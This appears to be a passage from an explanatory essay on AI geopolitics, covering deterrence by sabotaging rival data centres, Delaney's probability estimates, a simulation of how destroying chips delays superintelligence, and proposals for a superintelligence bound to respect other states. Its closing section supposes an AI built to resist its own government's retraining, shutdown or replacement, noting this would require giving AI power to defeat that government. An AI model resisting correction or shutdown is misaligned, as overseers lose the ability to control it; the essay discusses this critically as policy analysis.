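Sabotage avoids the main weakness of sanctions, because it works even if the target needs nothing from its attacker. The threat of sabotage is a form of deterrence by denial, since a state leading in AI can't benefit from machines that don't work. A state that seized foreign clusters to speed up a bid for dominance would face the same threat. But sabotage has to happen early, because a state that was already far enough ahead could probably defend its machines or retaliate overwhelmingly.

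Bombing a foreign data centre to stop the training of a powerful model would normally breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, because training a model is not an armed attack. Building data centres far from cities, as proposed so that strikes kill fewer people, could also make them easier to seize by fait accompli.

The threat may not be credible either. Hendrycks et al. note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built nuclear arsenals.

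Delaney tests the theory by assuming that the United States leads and China has to decide whether to attack.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects an American ASI to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are Delaney's judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%.

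Delaney's doubts mainly concern escalation and unclear limits. China might fear a nuclear war, or expect to catch up without attacking. The United States could also enlarge its clusters gradually, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. But uncertainty about the limit can itself deter, and China could start with minor sabotage to show that it was serious.

Stable deterrence of this kind would also need agreements. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend inspections and an understanding that neither side will fortify its data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002, so a leading state may not agree to stay vulnerable for long.

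### How long destroying chips would delay a rival

Even a successful attack might not achieve much. One simulation removes part of the computing capacity that the United States and China are forecast to have, then estimates how much later each country would reach superintelligence.

| Target | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing chips | Little delay, because new chips soon replace them |
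| Chip factories | Delay up to nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Chips and factories | Similar maximum delay, but attacks remain useful for longer |
| Chips and factories, then 90% of new chips every month | Much longer delay |

No scenario produced a delay of more than three years when the attack came in the last year before superintelligence. An attacker would also have to destroy several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons.

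The simulation depends on a chain of forecasts, including that AI will rapidly improve itself, which may not happen. It also assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace, although investors might refuse to pay for sites that a rival keeps bombing. Ukraine's strikes on Yandex suggest that replacing sites can be much slower, but Russia was under sanctions, unlike the United States, and was not close to superintelligence.

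In the simulation, the victim can recover much of the lost time by seizing computing capacity at home. Giving 90% of the surviving capacity to the leading AI company almost cancels the delay from attacks on both chips and factories. Sabotage could therefore give a government a strong motive to requisition its own companies' machines, with national defence as a plausible legal basis.

### Building AI that respects other states

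Countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea can't match the leaders in AI, but they have some influence while the leaders still need their chips, factories and diplomatic support. One proposal calls for them to use that influence to secure access to the best AI, and to threaten to cooperate with China if the United States refuses. If they fall too far behind anyway, it calls for them to insist that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty.

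This is an attempt to turn temporary dependence into a permanent restraint. In return for accepting it, the United States would get cooperation and less risk of sabotage, and it could still become as rich as it liked. Delaney mentions a similar commitment, under which the AI would also block attempts to build a replacement without the safeguard.

The commitment would be very hard to make binding. An American government could retrain the AI, switch it off, train another one or bomb the data centres it runs on. To rule these out, the government would have to give AI systems enough political and military power to defeat it, which most voters would probably find unacceptable. Foreign inspectors could check how developers trained the model, but they would also have to judge who would win a conflict between the government and its AI.

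A weaker version could still help. If the armed forces relied on AI that refused unlawful attacks, a government that wanted to seize a foreign data centre would first have to retrain or replace that AI. Doing so would take time and might alert other countries.
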